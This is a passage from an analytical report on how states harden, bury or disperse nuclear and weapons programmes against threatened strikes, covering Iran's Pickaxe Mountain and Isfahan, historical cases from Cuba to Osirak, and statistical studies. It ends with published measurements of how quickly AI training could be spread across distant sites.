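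On the other hand, more than 13 years passed between the start of enrichment at Fordow and the attack. In that time Iran learned to enrich to 60% and accumulated enough material for about ten weapons. An air attack required most of the available stockpile of a special bomb and the cooperation of a president whom Israel could not command. The uranium was still missing afterwards, and Rodgers and Comstock's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* reports that Iran has kept building at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz.

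Burial probably accounts for only part of those 13 years. If Panetta was right, the United States could have attacked Fordow in 2012 and chose not to. Obama was trying to avoid a third war in the region, and in 2015 he reached a nuclear agreement with Iran instead. Panetta also had a motive to exaggerate what American bombs could do, because he was trying to talk Israel out of attacking. But even if he did exaggerate, American restraint can be explained without burial, because Obama's red line forbade a weapon and American intelligence agencies still held in June 2025 that Iran was not building one. Burial mattered a great deal to Israel, which had to persuade Washington to attack when it could otherwise have made the decision alone.

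The surviving uranium is also weaker evidence than it appears that burying Fordow worked. If most of it was at Isfahan, the tunnels there and Iran's refusal to let inspectors in protected it. Fordow's rock delayed an attack and reduced the number of countries able to carry one out. It worked well against Israel alone, but it did not save the plant once the United States joined the attack.

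## Satellite evidence of Iran digging deeper after the strikes

The June 2025 strikes spared one large underground site, beneath Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La (Pickaxe Mountain), about two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment complex. In July 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, wrecked an above-ground workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Rodgers writes in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that the head of Iran's nuclear programme then announced a larger replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". Digging began later that year.

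The project's dates are clearer than Fordow's because Iran announced it and commercial satellites have photographed it from the start. Iran began digging after a covert attack, several years before any American president publicly threatened this mountain.

### How analysts read the images

Rodgers and Comstock compared six years of radar images of the site. A radar satellite sends out its own pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. Flat desert looks dark, while walls, graded roads and other hard surfaces look bright. Comparing an older image with a newer one shows where something has changed, but doesn't always show what it was.

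The researchers added ordinary satellite photographs, which show how much bare soil is exposed, to find out what had changed. In the early years the amount of bare soil changed a great deal, probably because Iran was building roads. In 2026 the radar signal grew stronger along every road while the area of bare soil shrank, which suggests traffic and paving rather than fresh digging there. Sharper photographs from July and August 2026 showed new concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances, and fewer heaps of excavated rock and earth.

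Rodgers and Comstock divide the work into heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and a surge since then. Road activity has been higher in 2026 than in any earlier year. They think Iran has mostly moved on from excavation to fitting out the tunnels and reinforcing the entrances. The record road activity is therefore poor evidence that Iran is digging deeper.

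It is less certain that work sped up straight after the June 2025 strikes. Rodgers compared images from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and concluded that it had, because Iran had walled off the whole site and extended two entrances. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) describes a Washington Post investigation that reached the same conclusion, partly because the spoil heaps had grown.

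Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, disagreed and saw no acceleration, only the late stages of a project already under way. They thought the spoil near the eastern entrances had shifted because workers were finishing one entrance and piling rock over the other. Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*, had reported the wall's construction in April, two months before the war, so it was not a response to the strikes. The radar record fits their view better because the second half of 2025 falls in its quieter period, apart from some changes late in the year.

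### Estimates of the depth

Published estimates of the tunnels' depth run from 80 to 135 metres. The first estimate based on satellite images came from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It judged from the spoil heaps and other data that Iran was probably building at 80 to 100 metres, according to an Associated Press report carried in UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*. Al Majalla's *Iran’s nuclear fortress in America’s crosshairs* (2026) attributes that range to the Institute for Science and International Security, but the Associated Press had reported that the institute thought the tunnels could go deeper. In *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Sutherland and Cleary (2026) that the depth was very likely at least 100 metres. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*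 (Ben-Yishai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report for the highest range, 100 to 135 metres.

These estimates differ partly because the size of a spoil heap shows how much rock was removed, but not from what depth. The entrances are about 6 metres wide and 8 metres high, so a tunnel that size produces at most 48 cubic metres of rock per metre of length. A 500-metre tunnel would produce up to 24,000 cubic metres whether it was level or sloped, but one that sloped down by one metre in ten would end 50 metres lower than a level one. That is nearly the whole gap between the lowest and highest estimates. The thickness of rock overhead also depends on which part of the mountain the halls lie under. The Wall Street Journal's figures may come from officials with better information, but Israeli officials had an interest in making the site sound alarming.

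The difference between 80 and 135 metres may matter less to an attacker than it seems, because even 80 metres is beyond the reach of a single GBU-57. Fordow's halls were also out of reach until the bombs went down the ventilation shafts. Pickaxe Mountain must have ventilation too, but Rodgers and Comstock could not tell whether its shafts offer a similar way in, and they expect Iran has learned from Fordow. The entrances already have a U-shaped bend, which would stop a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and would weaken the shock wave from an explosion outside.

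### What may be inside

*Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that Israeli intelligence had concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the site in autumn 2025. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026), Israeli and American officials described the finding, which Israel had passed to the United States. Their accounts do not show that American agencies agreed with it. Asked about it the same day, President Trump said, "They may have, we don't have it on record."

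Satellite images neither confirm nor refute the claim. Rodgers and Comstock saw continuous construction, no extra security inside the site and no vehicles except construction traffic. They took this as a sign that the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium. But Iran could store centrifuges in an unfinished tunnel, and a few covered lorries among hundreds of construction vehicles would be easy to miss.

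The images are hard to reconcile with one detail of the Israeli account, Ben-Yishai's report that Iran cleared the entrances to its damaged tunnels at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan before moving surviving centrifuges to the mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security found that soil still blocked Fordow's entrances on 2 November 2025 and that probably nobody had gone in. If thousands of machines did arrive that autumn, many may have come from stores that the strikes missed. The IAEA has been unable since 2021 to verify how many centrifuges Iran makes, so such stores could exist.

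The purpose of the site is just as uncertain. It could be the assembly plant that Iran announced, an enrichment plant, or a place for weapons-related work such as turning uranium into metal. The assembly plant may no longer make sense, since the strikes wrecked Iran's ability to make the parts it would need. Iran's foreign ministry said in July 2026 that no nuclear activity was taking place there. President Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that satellite images could not settle the matter and that inspectors should visit. He was right, but his government has never let them in.

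### The sealing of Isfahan

In June 2025, American cruise missiles hit the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, where Iran probably keeps most of its highly enriched uranium. Iran probably regained some access through the northern entrance within days, and by November it had built two thick barriers in front of that entrance that would obstruct an incoming missile.

In January 2026 Iran began to close the tunnels instead. *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) reports that the door of the middle entrance was still visible on 24 January but covered with earth by 29 January. Lorries were also dumping soil at the southern entrance. Images from 8–9 February showed earth over the northern entrance too, according to Iran International's *All entrances to Esfahan nuclear tunnel complex now completely buried*. The second war began 19 days later. The entrances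 were still covered at the end of June, according to Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'* (2026).

The earth sealing the tunnels would dampen the effect of an air strike and make it harder for special forces to seize the uranium, as the institute's analysts explained in L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* (2026). But it also blocks Iran's own access, and reopening the tunnels would probably give an enforcer some warning, which may make an early attack seem less urgent.

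### How long each step took

The table covers Pickaxe Mountain and four other sites. One is a smaller tunnel complex from 2007 under a neighbouring peak. Another is Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where Iran rebuilt a facility that Israel had reportedly bombed in 2024. Each duration runs from the first to the last dated observation of a step, so the finished steps may have taken less time than shown.

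| Protective step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe: digging the tunnels | Late 2020 to November 2025, nearly finished | About 60 |
| Pickaxe: perimeter wall | Early 2025 to September 2025 | 3 to 9 |
| Pickaxe: rock over an eastern entrance | July to August 2025 | Up to 2 |
| 2007 tunnels: concrete, soil and rock over the entrances | 10 August to 14 November 2025, unfinished | More than 3 |
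| Isfahan: barriers against missiles | 24 October to 20 November 2025 | Under 1 |
| Parchin: concrete shell and soil cover | 14 November 2025 to 16 February 2026 | 3 |
| Isfahan: burying all three entrances | 24 January to 9 February 2026 | 0.5 |
| Pickaxe: concrete at the entrances | 10 February to 9 August 2026, unfinished | 6 |
| Fordow: obstacles on the approach roads | 10 to 18 May 2026 | 0.3 |

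Digging the tunnels took about five years, while most of the other steps took between a week and three months. A state that starts tunnelling only after a threat will probably finish too late, but one that already has tunnels can seal them in two weeks.

There is little sign that Iran has become faster at this kind of work. Images in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update* (2022) show that it covered an entrance extension at Pickaxe Mountain between March and May 2022, three years before the strikes. Similar work in the summer of 2025 took about as long.

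When the enforcer delays, the target has time for these shorter steps. In February 2026, while the United States was negotiating and threatening to attack if the talks failed, The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran was rushing to protect Pickaxe Mountain. Thairath (2026) described a 10 February image that showed fresh concrete over one of the entrances. David Albright, the institute's founder, said that month that "stalling the negotiations has its benefits" for Iran, because it was using the time to bury the new building at Parchin.

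On 17 June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program". Rodgers and Comstock found that construction at Pickaxe Mountain also continued at a high rate while the memorandum was in force. The institute argued that the clause should have stopped the work, but Iran, which denies any nuclear activity at the site, could reply that the clause did not apply. The bargaining models suggest that an agreement meant to preserve an enforcer's threat needs to name the countermeasures it freezes.

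### The threats of 2026

Fighting resumed on 7 July. On 13 July Trump said, "We're going to take out Pickaxe Mountain," and on 21 July he said the United States would hit the area "probably pretty soon". There were signs of preparation in September. *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) linked activity at an American test site in New Mexico to the problem of attacking the tunnels.

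By October the threat to strike Pickaxe Mountain was less definite. "We may have to go there," Trump said on 15 October, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump rules out US troops in Iran* (2026). He thought ground troops were unlikely to take part. Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that he also ruled out using a nuclear weapon in the war. On 26 November he said the United States would "absolutely hit" the mountain if it attacked Iran again, but that it had not seen "any real activity there". The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* notes that he did not announce a new attack.

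At the end of November 2026, more than four months after the July threats, there was no known strike on the tunnels. The institute had identified only one earlier hit at the site, on a probable air-defence vehicle near a spoil heap.

Iran did nearly all of the digging before these threats, as it did at Fordow. It has poured concrete since February, after more general threats of war, but most of that was in place before July. Rodgers and Comstock's latest image is from 9 August, less than four weeks after Trump's statement of 13 July, which is too soon to show much about how Iran responded.

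### Why the United States has held back

Acton thinks bombs cannot destroy the site and can at best collapse its entrances. Rodgers and Comstock suggest that the Pentagon might prefer to do this with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan. This could delay Iran only briefly, though, since it probably got back into the northern tunnel at Isfahan soon after the strike. If each raid closed the site for a month, keeping it closed for a year would take twelve raids.

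The United States may also have too few GBU-57s to repeat the Fordow attack, since it has been trying to replace the ones it used in June 2025. Ben-Yishai adds that planners would need to know the layout to within a few metres. They have had far less time to study the layout than they had at Fordow, because the Pickaxe Mountain site is only six years old.

Trump's explanation is that there has been nothing there worth hitting. "We follow the material," he said in July. Ben-Yishai similarly says the site was spared in June 2025 because it was empty or nearly empty. An unfinished tunnel is easier to attack than a finished one, but bombing it destroys no centrifuges or uranium. The simple example earlier in this report assumed that stopping the programme was worth the same every year. But at a site like this, a strike may be worth least when it is easiest, which gives an enforcer a reason to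 wait even though waiting makes the job harder.

Other reasons have little to do with the mountain. In early November Iranian officials were reviewing nuclear proposals that mediators had delivered, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). On 26 November Trump said he was giving Iran "every chance to make a deal". The war was also unpopular, and Vice President JD Vance blamed it for the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections.

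Iran has an interest in claiming that the mountain's rock and its own missiles protect the site. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, argues in *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) that available weapons cannot reach the site and that an attack would bring devastating retaliation. American officials have the opposite incentive, since it is less embarrassing to say that a site is inactive than to admit that they cannot destroy it. The public record does not show whether the site's depth, the threat of retaliation or its reported inactivity has mattered most to the United States. This would become clearer if the talks failed and the United States became convinced that Iran was enriching uranium inside the mountain.

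## Other programmes that were hardened, dispersed or struck in time

North Korea and Iran are the usual examples of targets that made threats against them too difficult or dangerous to carry out, but both are extreme. Few states have thousands of guns near a rival's capital or a plant under 80 metres of rock. Six other cases, from Cuba in 1962 to Syria in 2013, better show how often a countermeasure changed an enforcer's decision.

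### Cuba and China

On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning came too late to deter the deployment, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had approved months earlier. The first medium-range missiles reached the island in September, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed their sites on 14 October. Two days later Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States did not care.

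The Soviet missiles in Cuba crossed the red line and also made it harder to enforce, because each one that became ready could be used to destroy an American city in response to an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued on 16 October 1962 that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational, since nobody could promise to destroy them all before they were fired. By 20 October intelligence officials thought some could probably be launched already. The next day the general who would have commanded the strike told Kennedy that it might destroy 90% of the known missiles at best. By 28 October the CIA judged all 24 medium-range launchers operational, so even a strike that destroyed 90% would have left two or three.

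Enforcement would also have been more dangerous than Kennedy knew. His officials believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000. The officials also did not know that these forces had around a hundred short-range nuclear warheads. Forecasts for Cuba therefore understated the harm of retaliation, unlike those for Seoul, which have tended to exaggerate it.

Kennedy kept to his red line even as enforcing it became more dangerous, and he got the missiles removed. He used a naval blockade, the threat of an attack, a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He preferred a blockade to an air strike partly because the missiles would soon be ready. His brother Robert also objected to a surprise attack on a small country, and several advisers feared a Soviet move against Berlin.

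Kennedy drew no public line over China's nuclear programme, though the prospect of a Chinese bomb worried him deeply. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that the options under consideration included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about acting together, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

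Fuhrmann attributes this restraint partly to the expected military cost. But that April, a State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack. The Americans also knew too little about the target. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium reactor could have missed the enrichment plant.

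China began moving important industries deep inland in 1964, but most of that work came after the American decision and so cannot explain it. Even after China had the bomb, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking its nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969.

### Libya's tunnels and Syria's chemical weapons

Early in 1996 the director of the CIA, John Deutch, said that Libya was building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant. It was inside a mountain near Tarhuna, south-east of Tripoli. In April William Perry, the defence secretary, said that the United States would not let Libya finish the plant, and he refused to rule out force. Later that month one of his officials, Harold Smith, told reporters that no conventional American weapon could destroy the plant, but that a new nuclear bomb could. The Pentagon soon denied that it was considering a nuclear attack.

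Libya had been digging at Tarhuna for years before Perry drew the red line, so most of the difficulty of enforcing it already existed. Tarhuna resembles Fordow in that respect, except that the United States had not yet developed the GBU-57. The United States did not strike, but Libya seems to have stopped work soon after Perry's threat. When Libya gave up its chemical weapons after 2003, it declared only one production plant, an older one at Rabta. The threat may have contributed to the halt at Tarhuna, even though Smith had publicly cast doubt on it. Publicity, sanctions and pressure from Egypt are other possible reasons.

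Syria's chemical weapons are a rare case of a leader drawing the red line at a countermeasure. On 20 August 2012 President Obama said his line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". Syria moved some of its stocks within weeks. Leon Panetta, by then defence secretary, said Syria appeared to be securing them, and the United States did nothing. The episode supports the earlier argument that a threat against protective measures alone is hard to make credible, particularly when those measures have an innocent explanation.

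A year later, on 21 August 2013, Syrian forces killed more than 1,400 people with sarin near Damascus, by the American count. While Washington prepared to strike, Syria reportedly spread its chemical stocks over dozens of sites. The dispersal probably had little effect on the American decision, because the planned attack was meant to punish the forces responsible, and bombing the stocks could have released the gas. Obama said on 31 August that his top general had assured him the strike would work as well in a month as it would the next day.

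He then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse, and Britain's parliament had already voted against taking part. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and by June 2014 Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. Its forces used sarin again in 2017, so it had not given up everything. Hiding part of the stock from inspectors therefore helped Syria more than dispersing it to protect it from bombing had.

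### Two reactors bombed before they started

Israel issued no public ultimatum before it bombed Osirak in 1981. It first used diplomatic pressure to delay Iraq's nuclear work, according to History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, reports that Israeli agents also sabotaged the work in April 1979, setting off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse that damaged the cores intended for Iraq. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not declare a general policy of denying nuclear weapons to Israel's enemies until after the raid.

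Israel argued that it had to attack before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction, because bombing it after that might cause a meltdown, as Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* notes. Enforcement would have become much riskier once the reactor started, without Iraq doing anything to harden it. Begin's government therefore had a reason to hurry even if a bomb was still years away.

Syria's reactor at al-Kibar had little protection except its disguise. Bas and Coe date the programme to 2001 and the American discovery of the site to 2005, two years before photographs of the interior showed what it was. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the air force could destroy the reactor easily but that an attack without warning would cause "severe blowback". He declined because of this political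 risk, which Syria had not created, and Israel bombed the reactor itself on 6 September.

In the table, "time taken" covers the countermeasure, whether or not it was finished before the enforcer decided.

| Case | Date of the line | Countermeasure | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | 4 September 1962 | Making missiles ready to fire | 6 to 7 weeks after the first arrivals | Blockade and deal; missiles withdrawn |
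| China, 1963–64 | None in public | Moving industry inland | Years, from 1964 | No strike; bomb tested in October 1964 |
| Iraq before the raid | None in public | None that stopped the attack | – | Reactor bombed in June 1981 |
| Iraq after the raid | June 1981, general Israeli policy | Secrecy and dispersal | About 4 years to set up secret enrichment | Bombing in 1991 missed some sites |
| Libya, 1996 | April 1996 | Tunnels in a mountain | Several years, mostly before the line | No strike; work apparently stopped |
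| Syria's reactor, 2007 | June 1981, general Israeli policy | Disguise | Worked for up to 6 years | Reactor bombed in September 2007 |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | 20 August 2012 | Moving stocks between sites | Days to weeks | No strike; declared stocks removed |

### Did the raid on Osirak create a larger programme?

According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear programme had 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid on Osirak, and grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

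Iraq also asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, how to make its plants less vulnerable. Soviet advisers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse factories and to hide their heat from satellites. They also recommended walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing, so that Iraq could repair it quickly. The destruction of one reactor thus led Iraq to combine concealment, dispersal and preparations for rebuilding.

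Much of this comes from former Iraqi scientists, and not all of them are reliable. Colleagues and a former weapons inspector have accused one, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating his experience. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used several newer Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The Arms Control Association cites the same research, which included interviews with Jafar, for the view that the earlier effort had been "both directionless and disorganized".

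Other evidence suggests that Saddam already wanted a bomb. In 1975 he publicly called the purchase of the French reactors the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Hamza recalled an order in December 1979 to build one. Both accounts can be true, because a leader can order a bomb without providing the staff or a workable plan to build it.

The Duelfer Report, the official American investigation after the 2003 invasion, attributes Iraq's turn to secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s to both the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). If France had agreed to rebuild Osirak, Iraq might have put less effort into enrichment.

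Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so by these estimates, producing enough for one would have taken anywhere from less than eight months to five years. All the estimates assume that nobody would have noticed, but Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods at a site where French technicians worked continuously.

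France also had ways to stop the work. It controlled the fuel supply and planned to switch to a fuel less suitable for making plutonium. According to USC Dornsife, France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected weapons work. American documents described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained the danger.

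Reiter calls Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and Tamsett thinks Iraq could not overcome the problems this presented. The raid also made some suppliers more cautious. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that France, until then a critical supplier, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid.

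Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq kept buying foreign equipment, including West German centrifuge technology, and had one working centrifuge by August 1990. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. But by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several weapon design problems that would also have delayed a plutonium bomb, so the absence of a bomb that year is weak evidence that the raid worked.

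Reiter's argument about delay is more convincing, but the claim that the raid caused the programme's growth needs to be qualified. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged Osirak in September 1980. Saddam had reasons unrelated to Israel for wanting a bomb, and he would probably have spent some of the money anyway. The evidence that the raid pushed the work into hiding is stronger, because the reactor had been open to inspection and its replacement was not.

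Iraq's secrecy made the next attack on its nuclear programme harder. In 1981, Israel had needed less than two minutes over the target. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during a six-week air campaign, but many bombs missed, and some plants escaped damage partly because the Americans did not know about them. After the war, international inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained.

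### When states attack nuclear programmes

Political scientists have also studied larger samples, because individual cases can't show how common such attacks are. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted consideration as serious if a leader had authorised force, a government had asked another for help with an attack, or cabinet-level officials had argued for one in private. They tested statistically which conditions made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

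A history of violent conflict between two states was among the strongest predictors of whether one considered attacking the other's programme. The estimated effect was 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. States were also more likely to consider attacking authoritarian governments than democracies.

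As of early 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes since 1941, on Iraq and Syria, both of which had concentrated their work in one place. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire in 2024, a year before the strikes on Fordow and Natanz, so those strikes fit their explanation better than their forecast.

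In a 2009 version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither expected retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programmes, which seems to contradict the idea that countermeasures work. Yet Fuhrmann also writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. India also held back in the 1980s, when its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on India's own nuclear sites.

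These statements can both be true. Fear of retaliation may not stop governments from planning an attack, because they plan attacks mainly against dangerous rivals, which are also the ones best able to retaliate. But it may still make them abandon the plan. An analysis that groups serious planning with actual attacks would miss that effect, since it would count Gandhi's cancelled raid as evidence of willingness to strike.

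Bas and Coe concentrated on timing, testing their model on 22 episodes with an updated list of attacks and American intelligence estimates of how far each programme had advanced. They counted a programme as "nearing success" if the low end of the most likely range for the time remaining was four years or less. They treated what followed a successful strike or a major agreement as a new episode. They found that attacks were about three times as frequent when success seemed near. They argue, contrary to the findings of previous studies, that a programme's progress and intelligence about it explain most of these confrontations.

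The two best-known raids, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, do not fit this pattern. Bas and Coe classify both programmes as far from success before the raids, because neither country had finished a suitable reactor. Braut-Hegghammer likewise concludes in International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that states have struck enemies suspected of seeking a nuclear option, rather than those about to get a weapon.

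Part of the conflict may come from whose estimate is used. Bas and Coe had only US intelligence estimates, and for Iraq and Syria they inferred what an attacker would have thought from the state of the reactors. Israel's estimate of Osirak's output was eight times the CIA's, and Begin said after the raid that Iraq would have built three to five bombs. If Israeli leaders really thought a bomb was near, the 1981 raid supports the model. Attacks are so rare that reclassifying a few cases could noticeably change the percentages.

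### Threats that leave no trace

A more basic problem is that these samples contain only the programmes that somebody started. Suppose 20 governments want a forbidden weapon and all receive the same threat. Twelve believe it and never begin. Of the eight that go ahead, three have a single exposed plant and are bombed early, while five bury their plants and escape attack. The threat deterred 60% of the governments, but a historian who can see only the eight that went ahead would conclude that it never deterred anyone. The historian would also conclude that burial always worked, although some of the five might have escaped attack without it.

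Governments seldom admit that they backed down because of a threat. Libya never acknowledged that the tunnels at Tarhuna were a weapons plant, so it never had to explain why it stopped. Failed threats are therefore much easier to list than successful ones.

Early strikes also distort the record. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one vulnerable plant, and Fuhrmann notes that Israel had to destroy only that plant to cause a delay. Nobody can know whether either country would have buried later plants if left alone. Programmes that survive long enough to harden may do so because their rivals were already reluctant to attack, in which case that restraint could be wrongly attributed to the hardening. The opposite bias is also possible, because states that most expect an attack have the most reason to dig. Well-protected sites may therefore be attacked more often than exposed ones,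 as Iran's experience suggests.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Iraq's exposed reactor was easy to destroy in 1981, but its hidden plants were difficult to find in 1991, even for a much stronger air force. The Gulf War was a longer campaign in which the United States had many other targets, but the difference is large enough to support the conclusion that secrecy and dispersal made Iraq's programme harder to stop.

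The reasons officials gave at the time are also useful because they do not depend on comparing programmes. Four of the six cases ended without a strike. The target's protection may have been decisive at Tarhuna, and the missiles' growing readiness was one of several considerations in Cuba. Over China in 1964 and Syria in 2013, officials doubted the value of an attack or lacked political support for one. Six cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a target can be protected and an enforcer cautious without one causing the other.

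Enforcers also seem to respond more readily to a sudden rise in the cost of enforcement than to a gradual one, as Powell's model predicts. Kennedy acted within days as the missiles in Cuba became ready, and Israel bombed both reactors shortly before they could start operating. China is an exception. In August 1964 American analysts could see that its test site would be ready within about two months, but Johnson's advisers let the test go ahead because they did not think preventing it was worth a war.

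## Measurements of how fast AI computing could disperse or harden

The Soviet Union needed six or seven weeks to make its first missiles in Cuba ready to fire, and Iran spent about five years digging the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain. An AI project's countermeasures vary even more in speed. A project can copy a finished model in hours, but would probably need years to put a large training site under rock.

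Most of the measurements come from companies that were not preparing for an air attack. They spread training over several sites because electricity is scarce in any one place, and they put data centres in old mines because cooling is cheap there. Their figures show what is technically possible. A government that feared an attack might move faster, or its haste might cause problems that the companies had time to avoid.

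### Why developers keep training chips together

During training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data at the same time. After each batch, they adjust the model's weights slightly. They must share these adjustments before they go on, or each chip would soon be training a different model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips update each other several times a second.

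According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same building exchange tens. An ordinary internet connection is about a thousand times slower than the links between servers. The chips also have to wait for the slowest among them, so one bad connection can delay the whole run.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange of updates would take about eight days. The training run needs around 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

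A dedicated fibre link gives a very different result. At 10 terabits a second, each exchange would take about four seconds, and all of them together about 12 days. Developers can hide part of that time by computing while the data travels. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five thousandths of a second.

Developers without such a link can have their chips share updates less often. In the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine their updates. In its inventors' tests, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts data traffic by a factor of 500.

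The loss grows with the number of sites, because the copies drift apart. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computing needed by another 1.5, a dozen sites would need about 1.6 times as much as one, a hundred would need about 2.5 times and 10,000 would need about six times, though nobody has tested the pattern at 10,000 sites.

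Sites can also compress what they send by rounding the numbers or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in *Covenant-72B*. Their sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, so they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than sites that share everything at every step.

### The largest runs so far

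The table compares three models trained over the ordinary internet. I estimated the operations for the two 2026 runs with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once | 6 × 10²² | Chips computing 82% of the time |
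| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at once, 17 on average | 5 × 10²³ | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 over 40 days | 3 × 10²² | 63% of a data centre's output per unit of computing power |

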